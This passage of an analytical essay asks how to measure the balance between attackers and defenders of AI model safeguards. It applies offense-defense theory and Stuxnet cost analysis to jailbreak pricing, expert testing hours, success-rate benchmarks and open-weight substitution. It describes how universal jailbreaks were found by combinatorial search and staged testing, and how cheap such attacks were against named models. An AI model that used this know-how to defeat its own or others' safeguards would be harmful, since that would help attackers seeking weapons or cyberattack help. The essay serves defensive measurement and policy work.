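Biddle (2001) argued in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* that the balance depends mainly on the strategy and tactics armies choose, and reported that a theory built on these choices outperformed the usual one built on technology. In Lynn-Jones's summary of the reasoning, firepower has been so deadly since the late nineteenth century that an attack succeeds only if the attacker concentrates forces at one point, keeps them dispersed and hidden, suppresses the defenders' fire and moves quickly through any gap. This is much easier when the defender puts its troops too close to the front, with no mobile reserve behind them. Armies with the same guns can therefore get very different results. A 2005 review of Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* gives a milder version, in which the use of forces matters as much as their size and technology.

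Lynn-Jones doubted that this was offense–defense theory at all, as did many scholars at a conference on the subject in 2000. Skill belongs to a particular state, so one could count it as part of that state's power. It is also hard to judge an army's skill until it has fought a war. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid the problem by assuming both sides use their forces as well as possible.

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Two developers each spend $10 million on the same kinds of safeguards. The first builds them well, and the cheapest attack on its model costs $50,000. The second has left a published jailbreak unrepaired, so an attack on its model costs $500. The ratios of attack cost to safeguard spending are 1:200 and 1:20,000. The second developer then spends $10,000 on a repair, and its ratio also becomes about 1:200. If the balance includes skill, it has moved a hundredfold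 in a week, but on Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption it has not moved, because the developer could have made the repair at any time.

A similar effect probably explains part of the UK AI Security Institute's 40-fold gain, because the jailbreak that worked on the older system was already public. The software error in Anthropic's prototype also reflected poor workmanship and was unrelated to how hard it is to recognise a harmful answer.

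Whether a measure of the balance should include the developer's skill depends on its purpose. A government that wants to know whether a model is safe should include it, since attackers face the safeguards as the company built them. Someone forecasting how well developers could protect next year's models should leave it out as far as possible, because other companies can copy good practice. Leaving it out is hard because nobody knows what the best possible safeguards would achieve. A forecaster has to use the best-guarded existing model as a stand-in, and that model's safeguards still include its developer's mistakes.

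The attacker's skill raises the same problem, but attack and defence draw on very similar skills. This is true in computer security and in jailbreaking, where developers hire skilled jailbreakers as testers. If more people learn to jailbreak models, attackers become more skilled, but developers also have more testers to choose from.

### Whether anyone could prove it wrong

In *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*, a set of letters about the 1998 articles by Van Evera and by Glaser and Kaufmann, Davis, Finel and colleagues questioned whether the theory was useful. One complaint, which other critics shared, was that Van Evera's definition of the balance included so many things that make conquest easier that his main prediction, that wars are more common when the balance favours attack, risked being true by definition. Finel and Goddard also objected that Glaser and Kaufmann had ignored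 how each side's actions in war affect the other's, and had confused the balance with power and skill.

Van Evera replied by challenging his critics to find mistakes in his reading of history, and maintained that his theory had passed many tests. But Lynn-Jones notes that Van Evera combined the causes using his own estimates, which many critics thought other scholars could not reproduce.

The same circularity can occur in arguments about safeguards. Someone might say that attackers have the advantage because jailbreaks keep appearing, then explain the jailbreaks by that advantage. To avoid this, a researcher has to measure how much effort an attack takes before making a prediction. For example, a tester could estimate at a model's launch how many hours a skilled team would need to find a universal jailbreak, then see how long other teams actually take. Everyone could then see if the estimate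 was badly wrong. Canale's study of spam filters took a similar precaution by fixing its method in advance.

Finel and Goddard's point about interaction is harder to deal with. A safeguard's protection depends on the attack and on whether the other layers miss the same requests, so a developer can't measure each layer's protection separately and add up the results. Testers have to attack the whole system, and a clever attacker may change methods once the developer adds a layer.

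Researchers who study safeguards, though, can run experiments that researchers who study war can't. Nobody can rerun the First World War without machine guns, but testers can send the same attack at the same model thousands of times and remove one safeguard at a time. Sharma and colleagues, for example, compared refusal training alone with refusal training plus classifiers. The claim that nobody can test statements about the balance is therefore much weaker for safeguards than it was for conquest.

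### What Stuxnet cost

The most relevant sceptic is Rebecca Slayton, because she wrote about computers. Her 2017 article *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* challenged the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Her main example was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that the United States and Israel had designed to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment. Scholars had disagreed about whether Stuxnet showed that cyberattacks are easy or hard.

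Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. If the true figures were $300 million and $30 million, the cost ratio would be 10:1, a large advantage for the defence. The policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) identifies intelligence as the main expense. Engineers who run industrial machinery pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down, so the attackers could not simply steal it from a computer and needed spies on the ground. Slayton judged that the worm delayed Iran's programme by less than three months.

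The attack went ahead anyway, and this is her reason for rejecting a measure based only on cost. She proposes comparing each side's net benefit:

(value of a successful attack − cost of attacking), compared with (value of a successful defence − cost of defending).

Both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. If a delay's value is proportional to its length, a three-month delay would be worth about $2.5 billion, still well above what the attack probably cost. Slayton therefore thinks that neither side was likely preoccupied with costs.

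Slayton argues that each side's costs depend on how skilfully it manages complicated technology and how complicated its goals are. Large computer systems contain many flaws, which helps attackers because the defender is unlikely to find every flaw first. But a well-run organisation can catch common errors before releasing its software, keep scanning for new ones and install updates promptly. She attributes much of attackers' apparent advantage to defenders' bad management and attackers' simpler goals. A balance therefore exists only for a specific operation between specific opponents. Long (2017) likewise argues that the relative ease of attack and defence in military cyber operations varies with the target.

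Slayton's point about goals also applies to model safeguards. The same hosted model may be poorly defended against someone who wants one working piece of attack software and well defended against someone who needs fifty answers about a pathogen. The second attacker must also do laboratory work, some of which depends on the kind of unwritten knowledge that made Stuxnet expensive. A jailbreak may be a small part of that person's total effort and expense, while a computer criminal may need little more than the model's answer.

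Her point about value limits what anyone can infer from a cost ratio. A $5,000 jailbreak deters someone who expects to make $1,000 from it but not a group that expects to make $1 million, though the ratio is the same for both. The ratio measures how hard an attack is, but predicting how often attacks will happen also requires knowing what attackers stand to gain, which few of them will disclose.

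### Whether the data exist

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Brandon Valeriano (2017) agreed with much of Slayton's article but thought she was too pessimistic about data. He called Stuxnet a likely outlier and argued that scholars could build databases of the many cyber breaches that become public. He also argued that military exercises could help show how often attacks succeed.

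Slayton replied that she had chosen Stuxnet because it was influential, much as historians study the Cuban missile crisis without supposing that it was typical. She added that many victims keep breaches secret, and that successful intruders rarely describe the approaches that failed first, although these are part of the cost. She had also asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's cyber defence exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion takes, but the organisers had not counted, because recording each attempt would have distracted the people making them. The exercise was also too artificial to be a good source of data, because its purpose was to teach. Even for Stuxnet, one of the best-documented cases, Slayton could estimate costs only to about the nearest power of ten.

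A commentary from the Cato Institute goes further, arguing that there is little empirical evidence about cyber conflict, so people can believe whatever they like about who has the advantage. It adds that offence and defence are nearly impossible to tell apart in cyberspace, since a team that enters foreign networks to stop an attack looks much like a team preparing to launch one.

Tests of hosted AI models avoid several of these problems. The company's computers record every request without interrupting anyone, which let Cunningham and colleagues count the queries behind each serious jailbreak. The records include failed attempts, which Slayton had little hope of recovering for Stuxnet. Attack and defence are also easier to tell apart, although an individual request can be ambiguous.

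Her worry about artificial exercises still applies. People in a bounty programme work for a prize, on questions someone else chose, without fear of arrest. They may also do most of their thinking away from the keyboard, where no log records it. There is far less evidence about real attackers, because Talos could study only those who had left their logs exposed. A developer has no record of what people do with a downloaded copy of its model. We can therefore measure quite precisely what testers need to do to break a hosted model, but we can only guess how closely this resembles what a criminal or a weapons programme would need to do.

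### A rough answer for a named pair

Glaser and Kaufmann thought that such guesses could be good enough. They start with one defender and its forces, then estimate what one attacker would have to spend to win. Military planners already make this sort of estimate, which they call net assessment. Lynn-Jones points out that John Mearsheimer, a leading critic of offense–defense theory, used a fairly similar method to judge whether one country could overrun another in a rapid tank offensive. People who reject the concept of a balance may therefore still make most of the estimates needed to measure it.

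Many decisions don't require much precision. An estimate that could be three times too high or too low still separates a $500 attack from a $50,000 one, which is enough for a developer to judge whether a student could afford the attack. But it can't show whether the price of an attack rose by 20 percent last year, so rough measurement is better for identifying which attackers can get through than for detecting small trends.

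Lynn-Jones imagined a way to make the numbers comparable over time. Each year, the US Army would hold an exercise at its training centre in California. The commander of the defending force would get a fixed sum to spend on any troops and conventional weapons then on sale. The attacking commander would get more and more money until the attack succeeded in, say, 70 percent of the trials. The sum the attacker needed would be that year's balance. The 70 percent threshold is arbitrary, but that wouldn't matter much as long as it stayed the same every year.

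Lynn-Jones knew that the army was unlikely to run such an exercise for political scientists. Running one with AI models would be fairly cheap. Engineers could get $1 million to protect a model with any safeguards available at the time, while paid attackers tried to break them with rising budgets. The rules would have to limit how many harmless requests the safeguards could block, perhaps to one in a thousand, or the engineers could win by blocking everything. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of companies' safeguards already resemble the attacking half of this exercise. But the companies don't disclose what they spent on those safeguards, so the results can't show how much protection a given sum buys.

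### Adding the balances together

Even a perfect series of such exercises would have to measure 72 balances to cover four developers, three areas of misuse, three types of attacker and two ways of accessing a model. A few could represent the rest if they usually rose and fell together, but Davies's team found one model far harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms, and FAR.AI found large differences between companies.

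One could try to average them. Lynn-Jones compares the offense–defense balance with inflation, which governments measure by tracking the price of a basket of goods that most people don't buy regularly. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it shows trends, and people use it to set wages and interest rates. A similar index for jailbreaks is easy to construct, as these invented prices show.

| | First year | Second year |
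|---|---|---|
| Price of an attack in biology | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Price of an attack in computer security | $1,000 | $500 |
| Average with equal weights | $1,000 | $5,250 |
| Average with 95 percent of the weight on computer security | $1,000 | $975 |

The choice of weights largely determines the result. With equal weights, attacks have become more than five times as expensive. If the weights reflect how often people attempt each kind of attack, and 95 percent of attempts concern computer security, attacks have become slightly cheaper. Statisticians can take the weights for inflation from what households buy. For safeguards, the obvious weight is the harm that each kind of attack would do, but people disagree enormously about how likely and how deadly a biological attack would be.

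An average can also hide the fact that every part is far from it. Lynn-Jones found an example in Van Evera's treatment of the years before the First World War. Different countries had misjudged different parts of the balance. Van Evera decided that their errors cancelled out, so he recorded beliefs at the time as close to reality, although almost all of them were mistaken. A company whose safeguards are very strong for biology and very weak for computer security could likewise get a middling score that describes neither.

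The sceptics' arguments therefore support only their mildest claim, that researchers have no good way to combine their results into one figure that people with different fears would accept. Researchers can still define the balance in safeguards, and they can measure it at least roughly when they name the developer, the subject, the attacker and the level of success.

General statements about direction are still possible. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doesn't settle whether cyberspace favours attackers. It considers only how AI might shift the current balance, on the grounds that the direction is worth knowing either way. If most of the 72 balances moved toward attackers in the same year, we could say without choosing weights that attackers were generally gaining, though some defenders might still be doing well. This could happen if one cause affected many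 models at once, such as a cheap attacking program that worked on most of them. The automated searches of 2025 and 2026 are the best candidate so far, but in tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, the same attacking models succeeded on most requests against DeepSeek-V3 and on almost none against Claude 4 Sonnet.

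## Whether the price of a jailbreak measures the balance

FAR.AI, a research organisation, has come closest to measuring the attacker's side of the balance for named models. In July 2026 it estimated how much an attacker would have to pay to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The estimates ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. FAR.AI treats a higher price as a sign of stronger safeguards.

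### How the test worked

The four models were Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. FAR.AI reached them through the interfaces the companies sell to businesses, so each attack had to get past the companies' filters as well as the model's refusals. There were 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions that gave no reason for asking, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

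The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. It tested 1,500 combinations. Software picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500.

Running every attack on every request against all four models would have taken more than two million queries, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72. An attack could pass in one domain and fail in the other four.

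The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of the set, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert tester's 500 attacks included 385 for Grok, or 77 percent, and 231 for Gemini. Someone who already knew which techniques tend to work therefore hardly had to search for a universal jailbreak for Grok. Neither set contained one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The exception was biology, where no attack was universal even for Grok or Gemini, probably because both companies' filters rejected at least 80 percent of the plain biology requests before the model answered. Some requests, by contrast, needed no jailbreak. When the researchers asked Grok each of the 180 technical questions ten times without one, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them.

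### Why one model has several prices

FAR.AI calculated the price in more than one way, and the results for the same model differ by a factor of ten or more.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per universal jailbreak, all domains | $58 | $278 |
| Estimated cost of finding one in a chosen domain, with a quick first test | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| The same without the quick first test | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
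| Biology | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

The first row shows the total cost of the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks among them. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,700. The second and third rows, which exclude biology, show the estimated cost of finding one jailbreak in a single domain and being confident that it is reliable. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is above $14,200 in every domain.

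The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also gives a price of $24 for jailbreaking Grok in the cyber domain, apparently using the first kind of average for that domain alone. It can be lower than $58 because the overall average counts a jailbreak that works in several domains only once. That method makes cyber Grok's weakest domain, but the method in the second row puts cyber at $206, the highest price of any domain in which Grok failed. The choice of method can therefore change which domain looks weakest, though FAR.AI found that it didn't change which model was easier to break.

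The launch post also says the $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report doesn't support that, since $58 bought a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak was universal in biology. The claim that prices varied "more than a hundredfold" also depends on the method, because it compares an average for Grok with a lower limit for the strongest models. On the second row's method, Grok's median price across the five domains was $164, and the gap was still very large, at least 87-fold.

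### The formula

The second row comes from multiplying four numbers:

price = cost per attempt × tests per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

A candidate is one combination of techniques that the attacker tries. In this invented example, each test costs $0.05. The attacker tests every candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. If 5 percent of candidates pass and each of those gets 95 more tests, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 tests per candidate.

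The 95 further tests bring the total to 103. FAR.AI calculated that an attacker needs this many to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time. The chance of accepting the worse jailbreak would then be 5 percent, and the chance of rejecting the better one 20 percent. An attacker satisfied with a rougher check could run far fewer tests.

If 10 of 1,500 candidates would pass, the attacker has to try about 150 to find one. With a correction of 1.5 for near-duplicates, the price is

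$0.05 × 12.75 × 150 × 1.5 = about $143.

Without the quick first test, every candidate would need all 103 attempts, and the price would rise to about $1,160. This is why the figures in the third row of the table are roughly five to eleven times those in the second.

The correction for near-duplicates accounts for the possibility that ten working candidates may be one idea with small changes. FAR.AI reasons that a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than a model with one. For ten equally good candidates, the correction factor would be 1 if no two shared a technique, 1.5 if each pair had about 6 percent of their techniques in common, and 10 if all ten were identical.

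That is true, but it is no reason to adjust the attacker's cost. Someone who tries candidates at random will find a working one after about 150 tries, whether or not the ten that work resemble one another. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten with one fix.

The formula also makes the price of a jailbreak depend on what the company charges its customers. If the company in the example halved its prices, the jailbreak would cost about $72, although the safeguards would be no weaker. For the same reason, an expensive model looks better guarded than a cheaper one with equally strong safeguards. Reporting the number of attempts, about 2,900 in this example, would avoid the problem.

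When FAR.AI varied only the number of requests in the quick first test, Gemini's median price ranged from $285 to $3,300 and Grok's from $122 to $925. Grok stayed cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini at every setting, and both stayed far cheaper than the other two models. The prices are therefore good evidence of how these models rank but poor evidence of how much an attacker would have to spend.

### Two models with the same limit

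When no candidate works, the formula gives an infinite price, so FAR.AI used a standard statistical rule. If n independent tries all fail, the true success rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/n. After 1,500 failures, for example, that maximum is about one candidate in 500. FAR.AI used the maximum success rate to calculate the lower limit of $14,200 on the price of a search.

The limit depends on how many candidates FAR.AI tried. If it had tried ten times as many without success, the limit would have risen to about $142,000 with no change in the models. The limit is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show which is hardest to break. For example, one of the two unbroken models could cost $15,000 to break and the other $15 million.

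The $14,200 figure is the average cost of a search, so an attacker whose search ends early would spend less. If one candidate in 500 works, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of finding a working one in the first 50 tries, at a tenth of the average cost.

The more serious limitation is that the estimate covers only this kind of search, so its $14,200 limit doesn't apply to other methods. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI had failed to break, to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had also found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute's experts had needed only six hours to develop one for computer security that spring. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, those six hours would cost $600. OpenAI changed the safeguards between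 the two tests, so the defences weren't quite the same.

### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. Such attacks can work much better against strong safeguards, but each one requires its own search, which was impractical for so many combinations and requests. FAR.AI presented the test as a minimum standard that any leading model should meet.

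Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that a determined expert can usually break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but needs weeks. At the same assumed $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks of labour would cost $12,000. This is close to FAR.AI's lower limit only by coincidence, because that limit is for queries rather than labour.

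The published price leaves out labour, including the time the experienced tester spent on the 500 hand-picked attacks and the months of work a team put into the software. FAR.AI says that its figures assume an attacker who already has its tools, and that they aren't market prices. For a weak model, labour could cost more than everything in the formula, because an hour of skilled work at $100 costs more than the $58 for queries.

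The formula also leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts. In the invented example, the attacker makes about 2,900 attempts. If the company closed an account after every 100 attempts and a new one cost $20, replacements would add about $580 to a bill of $143. Gleave thinks bans are weak at present because resellers make new accounts easy to get, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If the attacker lost $100 with each account, the extra cost would be about $2,900, even if the safeguards that screen requests had not improved. A price calculated without account costs can't be used to judge whether such a policy works.

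Errors in grading probably pushed the prices up. Three automated checks tested whether an answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough harmful detail. FAR.AI's staff compared the results with their own judgement of 600 answers and found that the checks had counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes but had missed 23.6 percent of real successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent.

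In biology, the checks missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67 percent on average and usually fail the test. The actual effect must be smaller, because the expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, an earlier model. The checks probably miss fewer of the full, detailed answers that the best jailbreaks produce. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it appears.

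FAR.AI argues that the errors don't affect comparisons between models, because the miss rates for Gemini and Grok 4.3 were similar. But the miss rate for the strongest models is unknown. FAR.AI's staff reviewed 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second look, found no real successes, so they couldn't measure how often the checks miss one.

Even a perfectly measured jailbreak price would give only the attacker's half of the cost ratio, because the leaderboard doesn't include what the companies spent on defence. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which supports the view that investment matters but doesn't show how much protection each dollar bought.

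The price of a jailbreak also doesn't reflect how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Fable 5's filters blocked all of FAR.AI's harmful requests before the model could answer, but a filter that blocked every request, harmful or not, would do equally well. Gleave recalls asking Fable 5 how sake ferments and being switched to a weaker model.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. A model can't reach the top by refusing everything. But the index starts with areas of harm that have almost no legitimate use, where harmful and harmless requests are easiest to separate. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about ordinary security work, where false positives are hardest to avoid. The index also doesn't estimate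 the attacker's costs.

Gleave nevertheless concludes that defence is now dominant when someone wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation. He had spent a decade expecting attackers to keep the advantage. He argues that the model now has to understand the harmful aim and keep helping for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. He is much less hopeful about requests that could be innocent. His argument about how hard attacks have become is plausible, and it fits the gap between the four models. The leaderboard can't confirm it, because it doesn't measure long conversations or defenders' spending.

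### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

An attacker who pays for a jailbreak wants correct answers. FAR.AI checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks make models less accurate, so the price of useful help may be higher than the leaderboard suggests.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with harmless questions. Judging a bomb design takes an expert, but anyone can check a sum. The researchers made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared the results with those of the unrestricted models. They defined the jailbreak tax as

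(normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy,

counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally gets 95 of 100 questions right and a jailbreak carries a tax of 92 percent, the highest they found, it gets only about 8 right.

Some jailbreaks caused almost no loss of accuracy, but a high success rate did not indicate a small loss. Larger models also didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones. On this evidence, an attack success rate could greatly overstate what attackers gain, and defenders could hope that jailbreaks that got past their safeguards would often produce bad advice.

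A year later, that hope looked much weaker. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 percent when it could reason at length. Even when jailbroken, it did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

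The two studies used different jailbreaks as well as different models. Some of the highest taxes in the first study came from methods that heavily changed the question, which may have lost information the model needed. Most of the jailbreaks in the second also altered the question, but in ways that a capable enough model could reverse, and the study reported the best result from ten ways of asking. So the fall from 92 percent to single digits isn't all due to better models. But Zhu and colleagues compared the same jailbreaks across models, and nearly all of them did no more damage to a stronger model than to a weaker one.

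The strongest attack was also among those that reduced accuracy least. An automated search developed by the UK AI Security Institute got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology requests, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2 percent of its accuracy. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers didn't reduce accuracy further. Attackers who have the resources to run such a search can therefore get past the classifiers with little loss in the quality of the answers.

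Performance fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required only memory. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8 percent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12 percent on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task, not just answer questions, the average loss was 40 percent.

Small losses in accuracy can also compound. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row, and the model normally gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it gets all ten right about 35 percent of the time. A tax of 7.7 percent lowers that to about 16 percent, and a tax of 33.1 percent lowers it to less than 1 percent. An expert, unlike a novice, could catch some of the errors and ask again.

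Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right for the strongest models. The tax still gives some protection against novices with complicated projects, but it varies too much between attacks to add to FAR.AI's price as a fixed percentage.

### Dollars, hours and success rates

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by the hours experts need to break them. The time it needed to find a universal biology jailbreak, for example, rose from ten minutes to seven hours. This measure captures most of what FAR.AI's price omits, because experts adapt to each refusal and the measure counts their skilled work directly. It can also rank two models that withstand every ready-made attack, if an expert needs a day to break one and a month to break the other.

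The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is also an imperfect measure. Experts are scarce, so each result usually comes from a single search by one team, and luck can affect it a lot. Experts also improve, so if a team breaks this year's model in the same seven hours as last year's, the safeguards may have improved at the same rate as the team. Automated searches also reduce the hours, even when the safeguards haven't changed.

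Success rates are the cheapest to measure and the easiest to repeat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same private tests on 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks each model's safeguards. In November 2026 the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 tries for one success against the first and 18 against the second. FAR.AI's test might have reported both models as "above $14,200", because both rates are far below 75 percent.

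At the other end, near 100 percent, the rate stops being informative. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI study, reports that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain. If attacks on another model also succeeded 99 percent of the time, a price or a time could show that one model took five minutes to break and the other five hours, but the success rates couldn't.

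An average success rate can also hide differences between people. In Gray Swan's competition figures, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once, and the safeguards held against every attempt by the rest.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much damage they could do, much as security staff grade software flaws. The grade would reflect what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how much it unlocks and how easy it is to use. This would help a company decide what to repair first, but it wouldn't measure the offense–defense balance, because a very dangerous jailbreak may have taken an hour or a year to find.

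The most useful measure of the balance would be the full price of a jailbreak, counting queries, working hours at a stated wage, lost accounts and a share of the cost of any tools. Testers could report each part separately so that a fall in the price of queries wouldn't be mistaken for a failure of safeguards. Success rates would remain useful for frequent checks between these more expensive tests.

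### What would show a trend

FAR.AI's four prices come from models tested within about two weeks of one another, so they can't show whether attackers are gaining. They also predate Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Rankings by F5, a company that sells security products, suggest that such results can go out of date in a few months. In August 2026, F5 ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, much as FAR.AI had (F5, 2026). A later edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* places Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Fable 5.1. F5's methods differ from FAR.AI's, so the newer ranking doesn't give Grok a new price.

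FAR.AI's data allow one small comparison over time, because it ran the same 1,500 attacks on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The ten universal biology jailbreaks found on Grok 4.3 disappeared in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. The random attacks also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

Repeating the same attacks on every new model would extend this comparison, but the results would increasingly depend on whether developers had fixed those particular weaknesses. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report so that they could fix what it had found. Suppose the old attacks cost $300 to run successfully this year and $3,000 next year, when a new team with the same budget and skill finds a new jailbreak for $600. Known attacks would then cost ten times as much as before, but an attacker who could find a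 new one would spend only twice the original $300. Testers need both figures because novices mostly use known attacks and skilled groups can develop their own.

The new team should differ from the old one as little as possible. If it had a better attacking model, the price might fall even though the safeguards had improved. Testers could separate the effect of the attacking software from that of the safeguards by running last year's software on this year's model and this year's software on last year's model. The company would need to keep the old model and its safeguards available for this. Each search would have to run several times to average out luck.

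Finally, developers would have to disclose what they spend on computing, staff and training for safeguards, and what share of harmless requests the safeguards block. They would have to use the same accounting every year. Anthropic has already published how much extra computing some of its classifiers use and how often they block harmless requests, so the largest gap is spending on the people who build and maintain them.

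## Whether guarding one model matters while others are easy to break

A jailbreak price applies to only one model, but attackers can choose among many. If someone can get an answer from Grok 4.5 that Fable 5 refuses to give, Anthropic's safeguards may have changed only which company's model that person uses.

Some people conclude that the strongest safeguards prevent little harm, and that strengthening them further would too, because attackers will use whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to misuse. Some capable models are poorly guarded, and others are open-weight, so anyone can run them without the developer's filters. FAR.AI accepts much of this reasoning in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, where it says security depends greatly on the weakest leading models that attackers can reach.

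### Whether attackers switch models

Some attackers do switch, like the one in Talos's logs who moved to an uncensored model after a refusal.

Attackers can also save money by switching to open-weight models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. For tasks like these, an attacker might choose the open-weight model even if Anthropic's models had no safeguards.

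Some people who are refused by one model won't find a substitute. FAR.AI points out that some may settle for something less severe, or alert security staff by trying several models. If 100 people ask a well-guarded model for help with a weapon and 60 of them later get it elsewhere, the safeguards have stopped 40. Nobody has measured the real share. Switching to another company's chatbot is probably easy, but running a large open-weight model requires expensive hardware or a company willing to host it.

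The assumption that the substitute is good enough is more doubtful. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The testers gave models 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The most capable US models developed the most severe kind of attack for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. The testers had turned off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the difference is roughly the capability attackers lose if those safeguards hold and they have to use Kimi K3 instead.

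In a simulated attack on a company's network, the US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17, but Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. So in July 2026, an attacker could have used Kimi K3 in place of the US models against a small, badly defended company, but probably not to take over Chrome.

But substitutes improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research organisation, includes an October 2026 test of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

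### How well the alternatives are guarded

FAR.AI's price gap showed that some leading hosted models are cheap to break, and Anthropic argued that weaker models could match the disputed output from Fable 5. Open-weight models are usually even easier to misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in UK AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

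According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That figure is an average, however, and the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models took about as long to break as closed models from less careful companies.

Open-weight models differ more sharply in that their developers can't repair downloaded copies. Removing the models' refusals also takes little work. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of further training, where each step is one small adjustment to the model's parameters. Only one person has to do this, because others can download the altered copy.

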